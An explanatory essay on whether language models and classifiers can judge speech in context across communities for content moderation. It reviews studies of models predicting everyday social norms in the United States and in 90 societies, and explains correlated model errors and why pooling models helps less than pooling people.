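# Can AI systems judge speech in context across different communities?

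## How machines judge speech and what reliable judgement would require

Content moderation means deciding which posts on an online platform stay up, which are shown to fewer people and which come down. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, dates the use of machine learning for this work to about 2016. Platforms have since begun to pass decisions to large language models (LLMs), general systems trained on large amounts of text. Some decisions are easy, since a link to a fake banking page breaks the rules wherever it appears. Decisions about hateful, insulting or rude speech are harder, because the answer often depends on who is speaking, to whom, and in which community.

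The question also matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. People disagree about values, and moderation is one of the few areas where researchers can compare a system's judgements of individual posts with those of the people concerned.

### Norms, values, rules and context

"Watch your back tonight, you old bastard" is a threat when a stranger sends it to a journalist after a critical article. It is a joke when the journalist's brother sends it an hour before a game of cards. If the journalist posts the stranger's message to show readers what arrived that morning, the journalist is quoting it. It is a greeting in the group chat of an amateur football club whose members have opened every match day with the line for years. The four cases differ in social context, meaning the facts outside the words that determine what an utterance does: speaker,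 target, audience, relationship, place, time and local convention.

The football club is a community, which here means any group with its own norms, whether a country, an ethnic or religious minority, a subculture or an online forum. A norm is a shared, usually unwritten expectation about which behaviour is acceptable in which situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) likens a system of norms to a grammar, which also defines what is acceptable without anyone having designed it. In an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people prefer to follow a norm provided that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Norms can also differ by person within one group. The encyclopedia's entry on *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes them as marking what is appropriate or forbidden "for various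 community members". For example, the club may welcome the greeting from a veteran and resent it from a visiting player.

Values are broader than norms. A value is something a person or group holds to be important, such as loyalty or equality. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) writes that values transcend particular actions and situations, while norms usually refer to particular ones. One value can therefore support opposite norms. Members of the football club may show loyalty by insulting each other, and members of a church choir may show it by never doing so. A system that had learned only that both groups prize loyalty could not tell which of them minds the word "bastard".

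Written rules differ from both because people draft them and can amend them quickly, which they can't do with norms. The people who write rules for platforms also try to remove the need for judgement. Chakrabarti and Willner, who both worked at Facebook, and their colleagues explain in *CoPE* (2025) that policies for frontline reviewers are meant to be black and white, so that many reviewers working separately reach the same answer. But a rule against threats doesn't settle whether the club's greeting is allowed. The platform would have to add an exception for banter between friends, and then define "friend".

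### Classifiers: a score and a threshold

The older kind of moderation system is the classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score text. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how a platform builds one. Policy staff write guidelines, and annotators use them to label a sample of posts. Training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match the labels, and the platform then runs the model on new posts. Annotators often disagree, and dataset builders usually keep the majority's answer as the single correct one, the gold label, which discards the minority's reading before training starts. If the guidelines change later, the old labels still reflect the old guidelines, and relabelling everything is often impractical.

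The best-known example is Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The API gives each comment a score from 0 to 1, which is the probability that a reader would perceive it as toxic. A mild insult that everybody recognises can therefore score higher than a vicious one in coded language.

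Each platform chooses what happens at a given score. In Talk, a comment system for news sites, the default threshold is 0.8, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*. A commenter whose comment exceeds it gets a warning and a chance to rewrite. If the second version still exceeds the threshold, it goes to a human moderator, who sees the score beside the comment. Jigsaw is now retiring Perspective API. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and cites falling demand for a standalone tool.

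Google's *Perspective Comment Analyzer API* describes an early version of the request format for such a classifier, with fields for the text and its language. The sender may add the article under discussion and the comment being answered, or a list of earlier messages. The sender may also include a community identifier, which Google added because norms may differ between communities and it wanted to explore separate models for them. The format has no field for the author, the person addressed, their relationship or the audience. Without its thread, the football club's greeting is the same input as the stranger's threat, so it gets the same score.

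Training data also limits classifiers. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) notes that a classifier's boundary between acceptable and unacceptable generally reflects one labelling scheme and one body of posts, so a change in policy or community norms can require new labels. Labelling schemes for hate speech vary because law, platforms and researchers share no single definition. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which trained detectors rely heavily on keywords and lose much of their accuracy on datasets they were not trained on.

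### Language models: a policy and a post

An operator can give a language model the standard at the moment it judges a post. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written for a freely downloadable model that specialises in this task, tells the operator to put the policy in the system message, which holds standing instructions, and the post in the user message. The model reasons about how the policy applies to the post and returns a label, with a short justification if the operator wants it. The guide recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and a few borderline examples. It also recommends avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", and sending ambiguous cases to a human, especially where regions or languages differ. This is sensible engineering, but most people would use words like "generally" and "usually"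 if asked to describe a norm.

The threshold can survive the change of method. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, join an instruction, a policy and a piece of content into one prompt *q*. The model estimates the probability that the content violates the policy, and the system flags it when

P(violation | *q*) ≥ τ.

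The team uses a separate set of labelled cases to set the threshold τ, based on which errors it most wants to avoid. When a model writes out its reasoning before the label, the reasoning usually contains the verdict already, so the label's probability ends up near 0 or 1 even in borderline cases. Liu and colleagues address this by sampling several lines of reasoning for the same post and averaging the results.

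Their sample prompt includes the post, the username, the profile text, the account's stated country, its follower count and some recent posts, which is far more context than a bare classifier gets. This context would probably help with the football club, whose members' recent posts are full of football. The prompt has no separate entry for the person addressed, the history between the two people or the likely readers. An operator could add some of this information, but some of it, such as a twenty-year friendship, may not be recorded in any database.

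Some designers leave context out on purpose. CoPE, a model that Chakrabarti and colleagues built, takes a policy and a text and returns 0 or 1. In training, the same text appeared with contradictory policies that required contradictory answers, so the model could succeed only by following the policy it was given. The designers wanted to stop it from relying on "cultural heuristics", general impressions of what hateful content looks like. They also excluded criteria that would require guessing an author's intentions. The resulting model is easy to steer, but it applies a community's norms only to the extent that someone has written them into the policy.

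An AI system's decisions can depend on how its written rules are formatted and worded. Palla and colleagues cite experiments in which using bullet points instead of paragraphs, or changing capitalisation, altered a model's performance. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that minor rewording of a policy can reverse decisions on unchanged posts. One response is to supply past decisions along with the rules, as courts do with precedents. Mazzoni and Failla tried this on two systems, Jev and Laya, which read policies in ordinary language but return only a choice or score, as a classifier does. Precedents generally improved Jev's decisions, but they often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it any better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

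In practice, platforms combine the two methods. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. It also says that OpenAI uses small classifiers to decide which content the slower reasoning model examines.

### Measuring error and agreement

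A system that makes yes-or-no decisions can make two kinds of error. A false positive is acceptable speech that the system flags, such as the club's greeting. A false negative is a violation that it passes, such as the threat to the journalist. These errors are commonly measured by precision, the share of flagged posts that really are violations, and recall, the share of violations that the system flags. The trade-off between the two can be drastic. In Chakrabarti and colleagues' harassment test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a precision of 100% and a recall of 17%, so it flagged no acceptable posts but missed about five violations in six. CoPE had a precision of 69% and a recall of 78%. This was a poor result by CoPE's standards, and its developers could not say whether the data or the subject was the cause.

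Other studies ask people to rate posts on a scale and ask the model to estimate the ratings. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between estimate and rating, ignoring its direction. Correlation measures whether estimates and ratings rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (perfectly opposed). A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, a model that rates every post two points too harshly has a correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error of 2. This error is also systematic, meaning that it recurs in the same direction, so asking the model a hundred times and averaging the answers would not remove it.

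Agreement among the annotators themselves needs a different measure, because two people who label at random will agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

If two labels drawn at random from a whole dataset differ 50% of the time, and two labels for the same post differ 47% of the time, then α = 1 − 0.47/0.50 = 0.06. The annotators disagree 94% as often as they would by chance, so knowing which post they were labelling hardly helps to predict their labels. α would be 1 if they never disagreed, and below 0 if they disagreed more often than chance would predict.

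A low alpha can result from careless annotators, vague instructions or real differences of opinion, and alpha alone is not enough to tell which. Some disagreement is normal. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments, and even those who all found a comment toxic differed over whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. When opinion is split, a model's measured accuracy is how often it agrees with whichever side had more annotators.

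### Three meanings of grasping a norm

Someone who reports that a model understands a community's norms may have tested any of three abilities: predicting the community's average judgement, predicting how that average differs from other communities' averages, or predicting the spread of judgement among its members. A model can easily do well on one and badly on another. In the invented example below, members of communities A and B rate four posts from 0 (harmless) to 10 (grossly insulting). Spread is the average distance between members' ratings and their community's mean.

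| Post | Mean in A | Mean in B | Model's estimate, for A and for B | Spread in A | Model's estimate of spread in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 1 | 1 |

The model estimates each community's average ratings closely, with a mean absolute error of half a point in each and correlations with the real means of about 0.99 in A and 0.98 in B. But it predicts no difference between the communities on any post, when A is in fact more lenient than B on posts 1 and 3 and stricter on posts 2 and 4. This is an extreme form of compression, the tendency of a model to estimate smaller differences between societies than surveys measure. The correlations are high because both communities judge post 4 to be much worse than post 1.

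The error matters near a threshold. If the platform removes posts that score above 5, post 3 should stay up in A and come down in B, but the model's scores lead the platform to remove it in both.

Post 3 also shows the failure to predict the spread of ratings. Half of A's members might rate it 1 and the other half 9, as could happen with an insult that some of them have adopted as a friendly name. The mean would be 5, a rating that nobody gave. A model that expects everyone to rate it within about a point of 5 describes a divided community as a mildly irritated one. A moderator who knew about the division might well want to ask who was speaking before doing anything.

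A system that predicted ratings perfectly might still get the norm wrong, because a norm depends on what people expect of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but guessed that only half of other landlords would be. People can therefore answer differently when asked what they accept and what their community accepts, so it matters which question a study uses.

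### Optimists and sceptics

The case for optimism starts with the flaws of current moderation. Human reviewers are overloaded and mostly forbidden to use discretion, and retraining a classifier for each new policy takes months. Bernard quotes Dave Willner, one of CoPE's makers, comparing current policy work to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". If a model follows whatever policy it receives, a strict forum and a permissive one can each have their own moderator, test a new rule in minutes and get a reason for every decision. CoPE offers some support for this. On hate speech it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 91%, against GPT-4o's 87%, and it runs on a single consumer-grade graphics card, which a small community could afford. The approach also appeals to the largest platforms, as Meta's move to moderation by language models in 2026 shows. Some failures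 of context also look fixable. Bernard describes research in which models from 2025 wrongly treated speech that quoted a hateful view to oppose it as hateful in at least 15 to 20% of cases, and prompting them to reason step by step cut the errors substantially. The evidence is weakest across cultures, because CoPE's makers tested it only on American English, and Willner listed performance in other languages and cultures among the open questions.

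Sceptics doubt that a written policy can capture what a community knows. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that the same words mean different things in different communities, that norms shift as members argue over hard cases, and that a model works from a "warped mirror of past language". The football club could add its greeting to a policy, but it could hardly list the insults that its members will turn into greetings next season. Neumann and colleagues also expect the community to suffer, because volunteers who stop applying the rules lose the expertise that kept the rules sensible, and may start to rewrite them in whatever form the model handles best. Wisniak (2025), in *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, warns that because most platforms adapt one of a few underlying models, a misreading of irony or of a reclaimed slur (an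 insult that members of the targeted group now use among themselves) can recur on every platform that shares the model, whereas human moderators do not all make the same mistake. A further objection is that however accurately a system predicts a community's judgement, it may neither understand that judgement nor have the authority to enforce it.

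## Predicting everyday norms in the United States

Some of the best support for the optimists comes from an experiment on everyday behaviour rather than online posts. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, asked language models how appropriate people in the United States would find it to belch in an elevator, play cards in church or flirt at a job interview. The models' answers were closer to the average rating in a survey than nearly all the respondents' own ratings were.

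### The experiment

The researchers paired each of 37 everyday behaviours, such as arguing, cursing and drinking water, with each of 15 situations, such as a bus, a bar and a family dinner, to make 555 scenarios. The human ratings came from a January 2023 survey of 555 people in the United States. Its organisers aimed for a balance of gender, age, political ideology and education. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers treated each scenario's average rating as the norm.

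The researchers gave the models a different instruction, which was to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. Each model answered five times per scenario, and the researchers averaged the answers. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and three newer models that August.

GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the human averages (a correlation of about 0.94). Its mean absolute error was 0.68 points, and none of the 555 participants came closer. Because participants could give only whole numbers, the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it then beat 553 of them. The newer models did almost as well.

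| Model | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, rounded | Mean error | Mean error, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Some participants may have drawn harder scenarios than others, so the researchers also compared each person with each model on only the scenarios that person had rated. The results barely changed. GPT-5 explained 91% of the variance, more than GPT-4.5, although its average error was larger. It ranked the scenarios slightly better but placed them less accurately on the scale. Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82% and often gave the same few numbers, such as 2.35 and 7.85.

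The true errors are even smaller than these, because the human averages are uncertain. The median standard error of those averages was 0.32, so even someone who knew the true national average would typically miss the survey's figure by about a quarter of a point.

For moderation, however, the scenarios leave out most of what makes speech hard to judge. "Curse at a football game" gives a behaviour and a place, but not who is cursing, at whom, or whether they are friends. The amateur club's "old bastard" and the same words shouted at a referee would fall under the same scenario and get the same rating.

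### The largest misses

GPT-4.5 made its largest error on waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72 and the model 3.02. The table below shows this scenario and four others from GPT-4.5's ten worst, with the errors of all four models. A minus sign means that the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
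|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

The waving error is hard to explain. Perhaps the phrase suggests someone waving alone in a bedroom. The error was specific to GPT-4.5, since Claude Sonnet 4 came within 0.13 points of the human average. It is poor evidence of a general limit on what models can learn from text.

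Strimling and colleagues suggest that people asked about reading in church thought of hymns and scripture, which a congregation reads together, while the models' ratings fit someone reading privately during the service. If so, the models may have applied the right norm to the wrong act. Moderators can make the same mistake when they treat a quoted threat as a real one. But GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction, so not every model has this difficulty in the same form. The explanation is also untested, because the researchers did not ask separately about reading scripture and reading a novel.

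All four models erred in the same direction on both cinema scenarios, kissing and mumbling. For kissing, the researchers guess that films and books show plenty of romance in cinemas but little of the annoyance it causes people sitting behind. "Mumbling" usually has negative connotations, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. The mumbling error is more worrying for anyone judging insults, because it suggests that a word's usual tone can outweigh what the behaviour does in a particular setting.

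The five examples are weak evidence, and the researchers call their interpretations of them speculative. Comparing errors across all 555 scenarios gives stronger evidence. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When one model overrated a behaviour, the others tended to overrate it too. A small part of this correlation comes from the survey, because a chance error in a human average shifts every model's measured error in the same direction.

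### Whether the comparison was fair

*LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), an admiring blog post about the experiment, calls it "rigged in favor of humans", because human answers define what is correct. But the rules also favoured the models in one respect, because the models tried to predict the average rating while the participants gave their own.

The survey's figures show how much this could matter. The standard error was 0.32 with about 40 ratings, so individual ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of roughly 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, their mean distance from the average rating was about 1.6 points. A participant who knew the average exactly but gave their own opinion could therefore expect to miss it by more than twice as much as GPT-4.5 did.

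Strimling and colleagues concede that the tasks differ, but argue that people who rate appropriateness are describing a shared standard more than their own taste. Someone who says that singing on a bus is inappropriate is describing what passengers expect, even if that person would enjoy the song. On this view, every rating is an estimate of the same norm, and its distance from the average is an error. The researchers cite work on pluralistic ignorance, the tendency of group members to misjudge what the others privately think, as evidence that people try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgements. But that work also documents people whose own view differs from their estimate of the general view, such as landlords who would rent to an unmarried couple but doubted that other landlords would. The defence is reasonable for behaviour such as belching in an elevator, but weaker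 for anything on which people know that they disagree.

An earlier experiment avoided this problem by giving people and models the same task. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) used a test that requires candidates to pick the best and worst response to each of 12 difficult situations at work. Ratings by 109 experts determined the right answers, which were not publicly available. On a scale from −24 to +24, 276 applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4. Two of the other four chatbots also did significantly better than the applicants, and the remaining two did about as well. The experts were Western, so a high score shows agreement with Western professional opinion about teamwork.

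The team behind the 2025 experiment removed this mismatch in a later study. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Karlsson, Vartanova and Strimling asked both six models and 320 people to estimate the average ratings. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, so the different instructions cannot explain all of the models' advantage.

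People did badly in part because they often gave extreme answers, as though each behaviour were simply right or wrong. Averages are seldom extreme. If nine people in ten rate a behaviour 9 and the tenth rates it 1, the average is 8.2. Someone who answers 9 knows what almost everybody thinks but is still off by 0.8, which is more than GPT-4.5's average error in the original experiment. Some of the models' advantage therefore comes from skill at estimating averages, which a moderator deciding whether to keep or remove a post hardly needs.

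The advantage also shrinks outside the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares four models with respondents in 90 societies. On average, the models beat between 46% and 82% of a society's respondents.

### Why pooling people helps more than pooling models

The follow-up experiment also compared groups of people, groups of models, and groups that combined both. People's errors differed from person to person, and averaging several people's estimates made them much more accurate. The models' errors were similar across runs and even across models, so averaging their estimates helped little. According to its preprint, the combined groups did substantially better than people or models alone.

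A short calculation explains all of this. Suppose that *n* judges estimate the same norm. Each estimate equals the true average, plus a bias *b* that all the judges share, plus an individual error. The individual errors are independent of one another, average out to zero in the long run and have variance *v*. When the estimates are averaged, the individual errors partly cancel, but the bias stays, because every judge has it. The expected squared error of the group's estimate is therefore

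*b*² + *v*/*n*.

In the invented example below, people have a shared bias of +0.3 points and an individual variance of 4, which matches the standard deviation of about 2 points in the American ratings. Model answers have a larger shared bias of −0.8 points and a variance of 0.09. The last column shows the square root of the expected squared error, in rating points.

| Who estimates | Squared bias | Variance of the average | Expected squared error | Typical error in points |
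|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 0.09 | 4 | 4.09 | 2.02 |
| 10 people | 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 1 model answer | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 10 model answers | 0.64 | 0.009 | 0.649 | 0.81 |
| 10 people and 10 model answers, each group weighted half | 0.063 | 0.102 | 0.165 | 0.41 |

One model answer is far more accurate than one person's answer, but the average of ten people's answers is more accurate than the average of ten model answers. Even eight people are more accurate than any number of model answers, because their expected squared error is 0.09 + 4/8 = 0.59, and averaging more model answers cannot reduce the error below the models' squared bias of 0.64.

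The mixed group does best because its two biases have opposite signs and partly cancel, leaving a bias of (0.3 − 0.8)/2 = −0.25. Each group's average has half the weight, so its variance counts for a quarter, which gives (0.4 + 0.009)/4 = 0.102. Mixing would help less if the biases had the same sign. With a model bias of +0.8, the mixed group's squared error would be about 0.40, still a little better than ten people alone. But a hundred people alone would have a squared error of 0.13, and giving ten such model answers half the weight would raise it to 0.31.

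Experiments on other tasks show how large the shared error can be. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Averaging thirty answers from one model cut its error by a median of 1.7%. Averaging would have cut it by 74 to 79% if the answers had the same spread but no shared bias. Letting copies of a model debate made their answers converge without reducing the shared error.

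Using models from different companies helps somewhat, but not as much as their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation *r*, the group is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases. Applied to the four models in the American norms experiment, whose errors had an average correlation of about 0.49, the same formula gives 1.6 independent judges. Better models may not cure this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly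 correlated among more accurate models.

Pooling models is still worthwhile in some settings. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability of events on a prediction market and used questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each model. On later questions, the weighted combination beat every individual model. A platform could try the same with norms, but it would first need to collect a community's own judgements of enough posts to set the weights.

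Mixed groups have also done well elsewhere. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combinations of physicians and models outperformed both physicians alone and models alone. But when Abels and Lenaerts, in *Wisdom from Diversity*, tested people and models on headlines designed to provoke biased answers, a simple average of the two groups scored between them. Only mixtures with carefully chosen models did better than strong models alone. A minority of the models showed gender bias individually, but the models' combined answer was significantly biased because averaging removed the noise in their answers but not the bias they shared.

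### One model in place of many judges

A model that is more accurate than almost every individual can still be a poor replacement for a large group of them. For example, a platform might receive 100 kinds of borderline post in equal numbers. Each human moderator misjudges a random 20% of the posts of every kind, while a model always judges 90 kinds correctly and the other ten wrongly. The model's overall error rate is 10%, half that of a moderator, but for people who write the ten misjudged kinds, replacing the moderators with the model raises the error rate from 20% to 100%. Appealing to the same model would never help them, whereas another moderator would correct a mistake 80% of the time.

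A panel of three such moderators, voting by majority, would be wrong in about 10% of cases, and a panel of five in about 6%. The true error rates would be higher, because these figures treat each person's errors as independent, and real people share some errors too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels in the sentence task were as informative as about four to six independent ones. Few platforms could pay five people to read each post. Where the alternative is one hurried moderator, the American results favour the model, at least for norms as widely shared as those about behaviour on a bus.

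The case for replacing people with a model is weaker when a platform wants to know whether the model is wrong about a particular community. Asking the model again, or asking a similar one, will mostly return the same error. A few dozen members of the community could reveal the error, even if each of them is less accurate than the model. They would have to come from that community, because people with similar backgrounds can share errors too. Ten moderators who have never attended a church service might all picture someone with a novel when they judge reading in church, and hiring ninety more like them would not correct the mistake.

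## Estimating norms and moral values across countries

Models may predict American norms better than most Americans do, but a platform with users in many countries also needs to know where norms differ. In 2026, Eriksson and colleagues compared the estimates of four leading models with ratings of everyday behaviour from 90 societies. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size and were often wrong about which societies were stricter.

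### Ninety societies, 150 scenarios

The ratings come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey that 25,422 people answered in local languages between July 2023 and May 2024. It pairs 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party. Respondents rated scenarios on a six-point scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The average for one scenario in one society is typically based on about 54 ratings.

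The models got nearly the same instruction as in the American experiment, but it also named a society, such as Rwanda. The prompts were in English, and each model answered five times for every pairing of society and scenario. The researchers tested GPT-5 first and used its results to predict that models would understate differences between societies and do better on behaviours people consider vulgar. They registered both predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both held for all three.

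A model can get the size of the differences between societies wrong, or their pattern, or both. To measure size, the researchers divided the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies by that of the survey averages for each scenario. A result of 100% means the estimates vary as much as the survey averages do. To measure pattern, they correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies. This correlation is high if the model ranks the societies correctly, even if it places them too close together.

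| Model | Size of estimated differences | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Mean error within a society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Sampling noise in the survey accounts for little of this. After the researchers corrected for it, the size of the differences was 47% to 54%, and the mean correlations across societies were 0.26 to 0.40. Depending on the model, 49% to 66% of scenarios had a correlation below 0.30.

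### How one profile can fit ninety societies

The results in the last two columns of the table mostly reflect what societies have in common, though they look like evidence of fairly good knowledge of each society. People almost everywhere accept laughing at a party and object to it at a funeral, so a model that has learned this much is roughly right in every country.

Suppose that society *s* gives scenario *i* the average rating

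*m*ᵢ + *d*ₛᵢ,

where *m*ᵢ is the worldwide average for the scenario and *d*ₛᵢ is the society's departure from it. A model that knew the worldwide averages and nothing else would answer *m*ᵢ for every society. If *m* has a standard deviation of 1 point across scenarios and *d* one of 0.6, the model's correlation with the ratings of a typical society would be about

1 / √(1² + 0.6²) = 0.86.

That is as good as the real models' results. The figure of 1 point is an assumption, but 0.6 is roughly the spread between societies that the study's numbers imply. Such a model could not tell societies apart, because it would give them all the same estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 gave every society the same estimate on one of the 150 scenarios.

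Within a society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as the respondents did. A general preference for cautious answers near the middle of the scale therefore doesn't explain why the models understated the differences between societies.

### When two societies differ by two points

In a hypothetical example, people in society A rate cursing at a party +1 and people in society B rate it −1. A model that ranks the societies correctly but shrinks the difference to 45% of its size estimates +0.45 and −0.45, a gap of 0.9 points instead of 2. Each estimate is off by only 0.55 points, which is less than the average error of any of the four models.

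As with the four posts in the earlier example, the harm depends on the platform's threshold. With a threshold of +0.5, the model forbids cursing in A, where people accept it. With a threshold of −0.5, it allows cursing in B, where people object.

The example favors the model by assuming that it knows which society is stricter. Eriksson and colleagues also found that the estimates reproduced, on average, only 17% to 44% of a society's real departures from the worldwide average, depending on the model and region. A society that is 2 points more permissive than average about something would therefore appear, on average, only 0.3 to 0.9 points more permissive.

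Doubling the estimated differences might seem an easy repair, but it would help only if the pattern were right. Let *r* be the correlation across societies for some scenario and *k* the size of the estimated differences relative to the real ones. If the model has the worldwide average right, its squared error, relative to that of a model that gives every society this average, is

1 + *k*² − 2*rk*.

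The table below applies the formula to a scenario with GPT-5's average values, *r* = 0.27 and *k* = 0.49.

| Treatment of the estimated differences | *k* | Relative squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them and use the worldwide average | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shrink them further | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| Leave them as they are | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Stretch them to the real size | 1 | 1.46 |

On such a scenario, GPT-5's estimates for individual countries are hardly better than one estimate for the whole world. Widening the differences between countries makes the estimates much worse, and shrinking them even more gives the smallest error. Some compression may just be good calibration, since a forecaster who knows little about a country does best to predict that it is close to average. The weak correlation between the estimates and the actual values is a more serious fault than the compression.

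### Better on kissing than on conversation

Results for individual behaviours varied widely around the average. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models did well and badly on much the same behaviours. At a correlation of 0.62, even estimates scaled to vary as much across societies as the true values would have about a quarter less squared error than using the worldwide average for every society.

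The survey had asked some respondents what a person who disapproved of a behaviour would think was wrong with it. The models were better at identifying the stricter societies for behaviours that respondents more often called "vulgar" rather than "inconsiderate" or lacking sense. This held after the researchers accounted for societies differing more on some scenarios than on others. They suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity. That is plausible, since advice for travellers on kissing in public in Egypt is much easier to find than advice on reading a newspaper there. But the survey covered only 15 behaviours, and kissing and flirting may have something else in common that matters more.

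The results are mixed for moderation. GPT-5's correlation for cursing was 0.42, the third highest of the 15 behaviours, which is encouraging because cursing is the behaviour closest to a moderator's daily work. The correlation for arguing was only 0.16. Moderators need to know how much open disagreement people tolerate when they decide whether a heated exchange has gone too far, and the models captured little of how that tolerance differs between countries.

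### Richer and poorer societies

The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies, as measured by the Human Development Index, a United Nations score based on income, education and life expectancy. The correlation between development and error ranged from −0.52 to −0.77 across the four models. This may be because rich countries produce more of the text that models learn from.

The study gives reasons to doubt that this fully explains the link with development. More developed societies tended to have less unusual norms, so a worldwide profile fits them better. They also drew sharper distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, and so resembled the models, which exaggerate those distinctions. After the researchers adjusted for both properties, most of the link disappeared, and for some models all of it did. However, development and sharp distinctions are so closely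 correlated (0.71) that statistics can't fully separate their effects.

The study also found that the models recovered 18% to 29% of the actual differences between Western societies' norms and the worldwide average, compared with 26% to 44% for Asian societies. If the models had special knowledge of Western societies, they should have captured more of what sets each of those societies apart. The West's advantage in overall accuracy therefore seems to come largely from having norms that match the models' general profile.

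The models' estimates matched local judgments less closely in Africa than in the West. The average correlation within a society was between 0.76 and 0.79 in Africa and between 0.86 and 0.91 in the West. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the smallest errors of the four models, was closer to the local average than 99% of respondents in one society but only 17% in another. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* found a similar pattern when it compared models' estimates of well-being with survey answers from 64 countries. The models' errors were smaller where human development was higher, and they also understated the differences between countries.

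### Moral values in 48 countries

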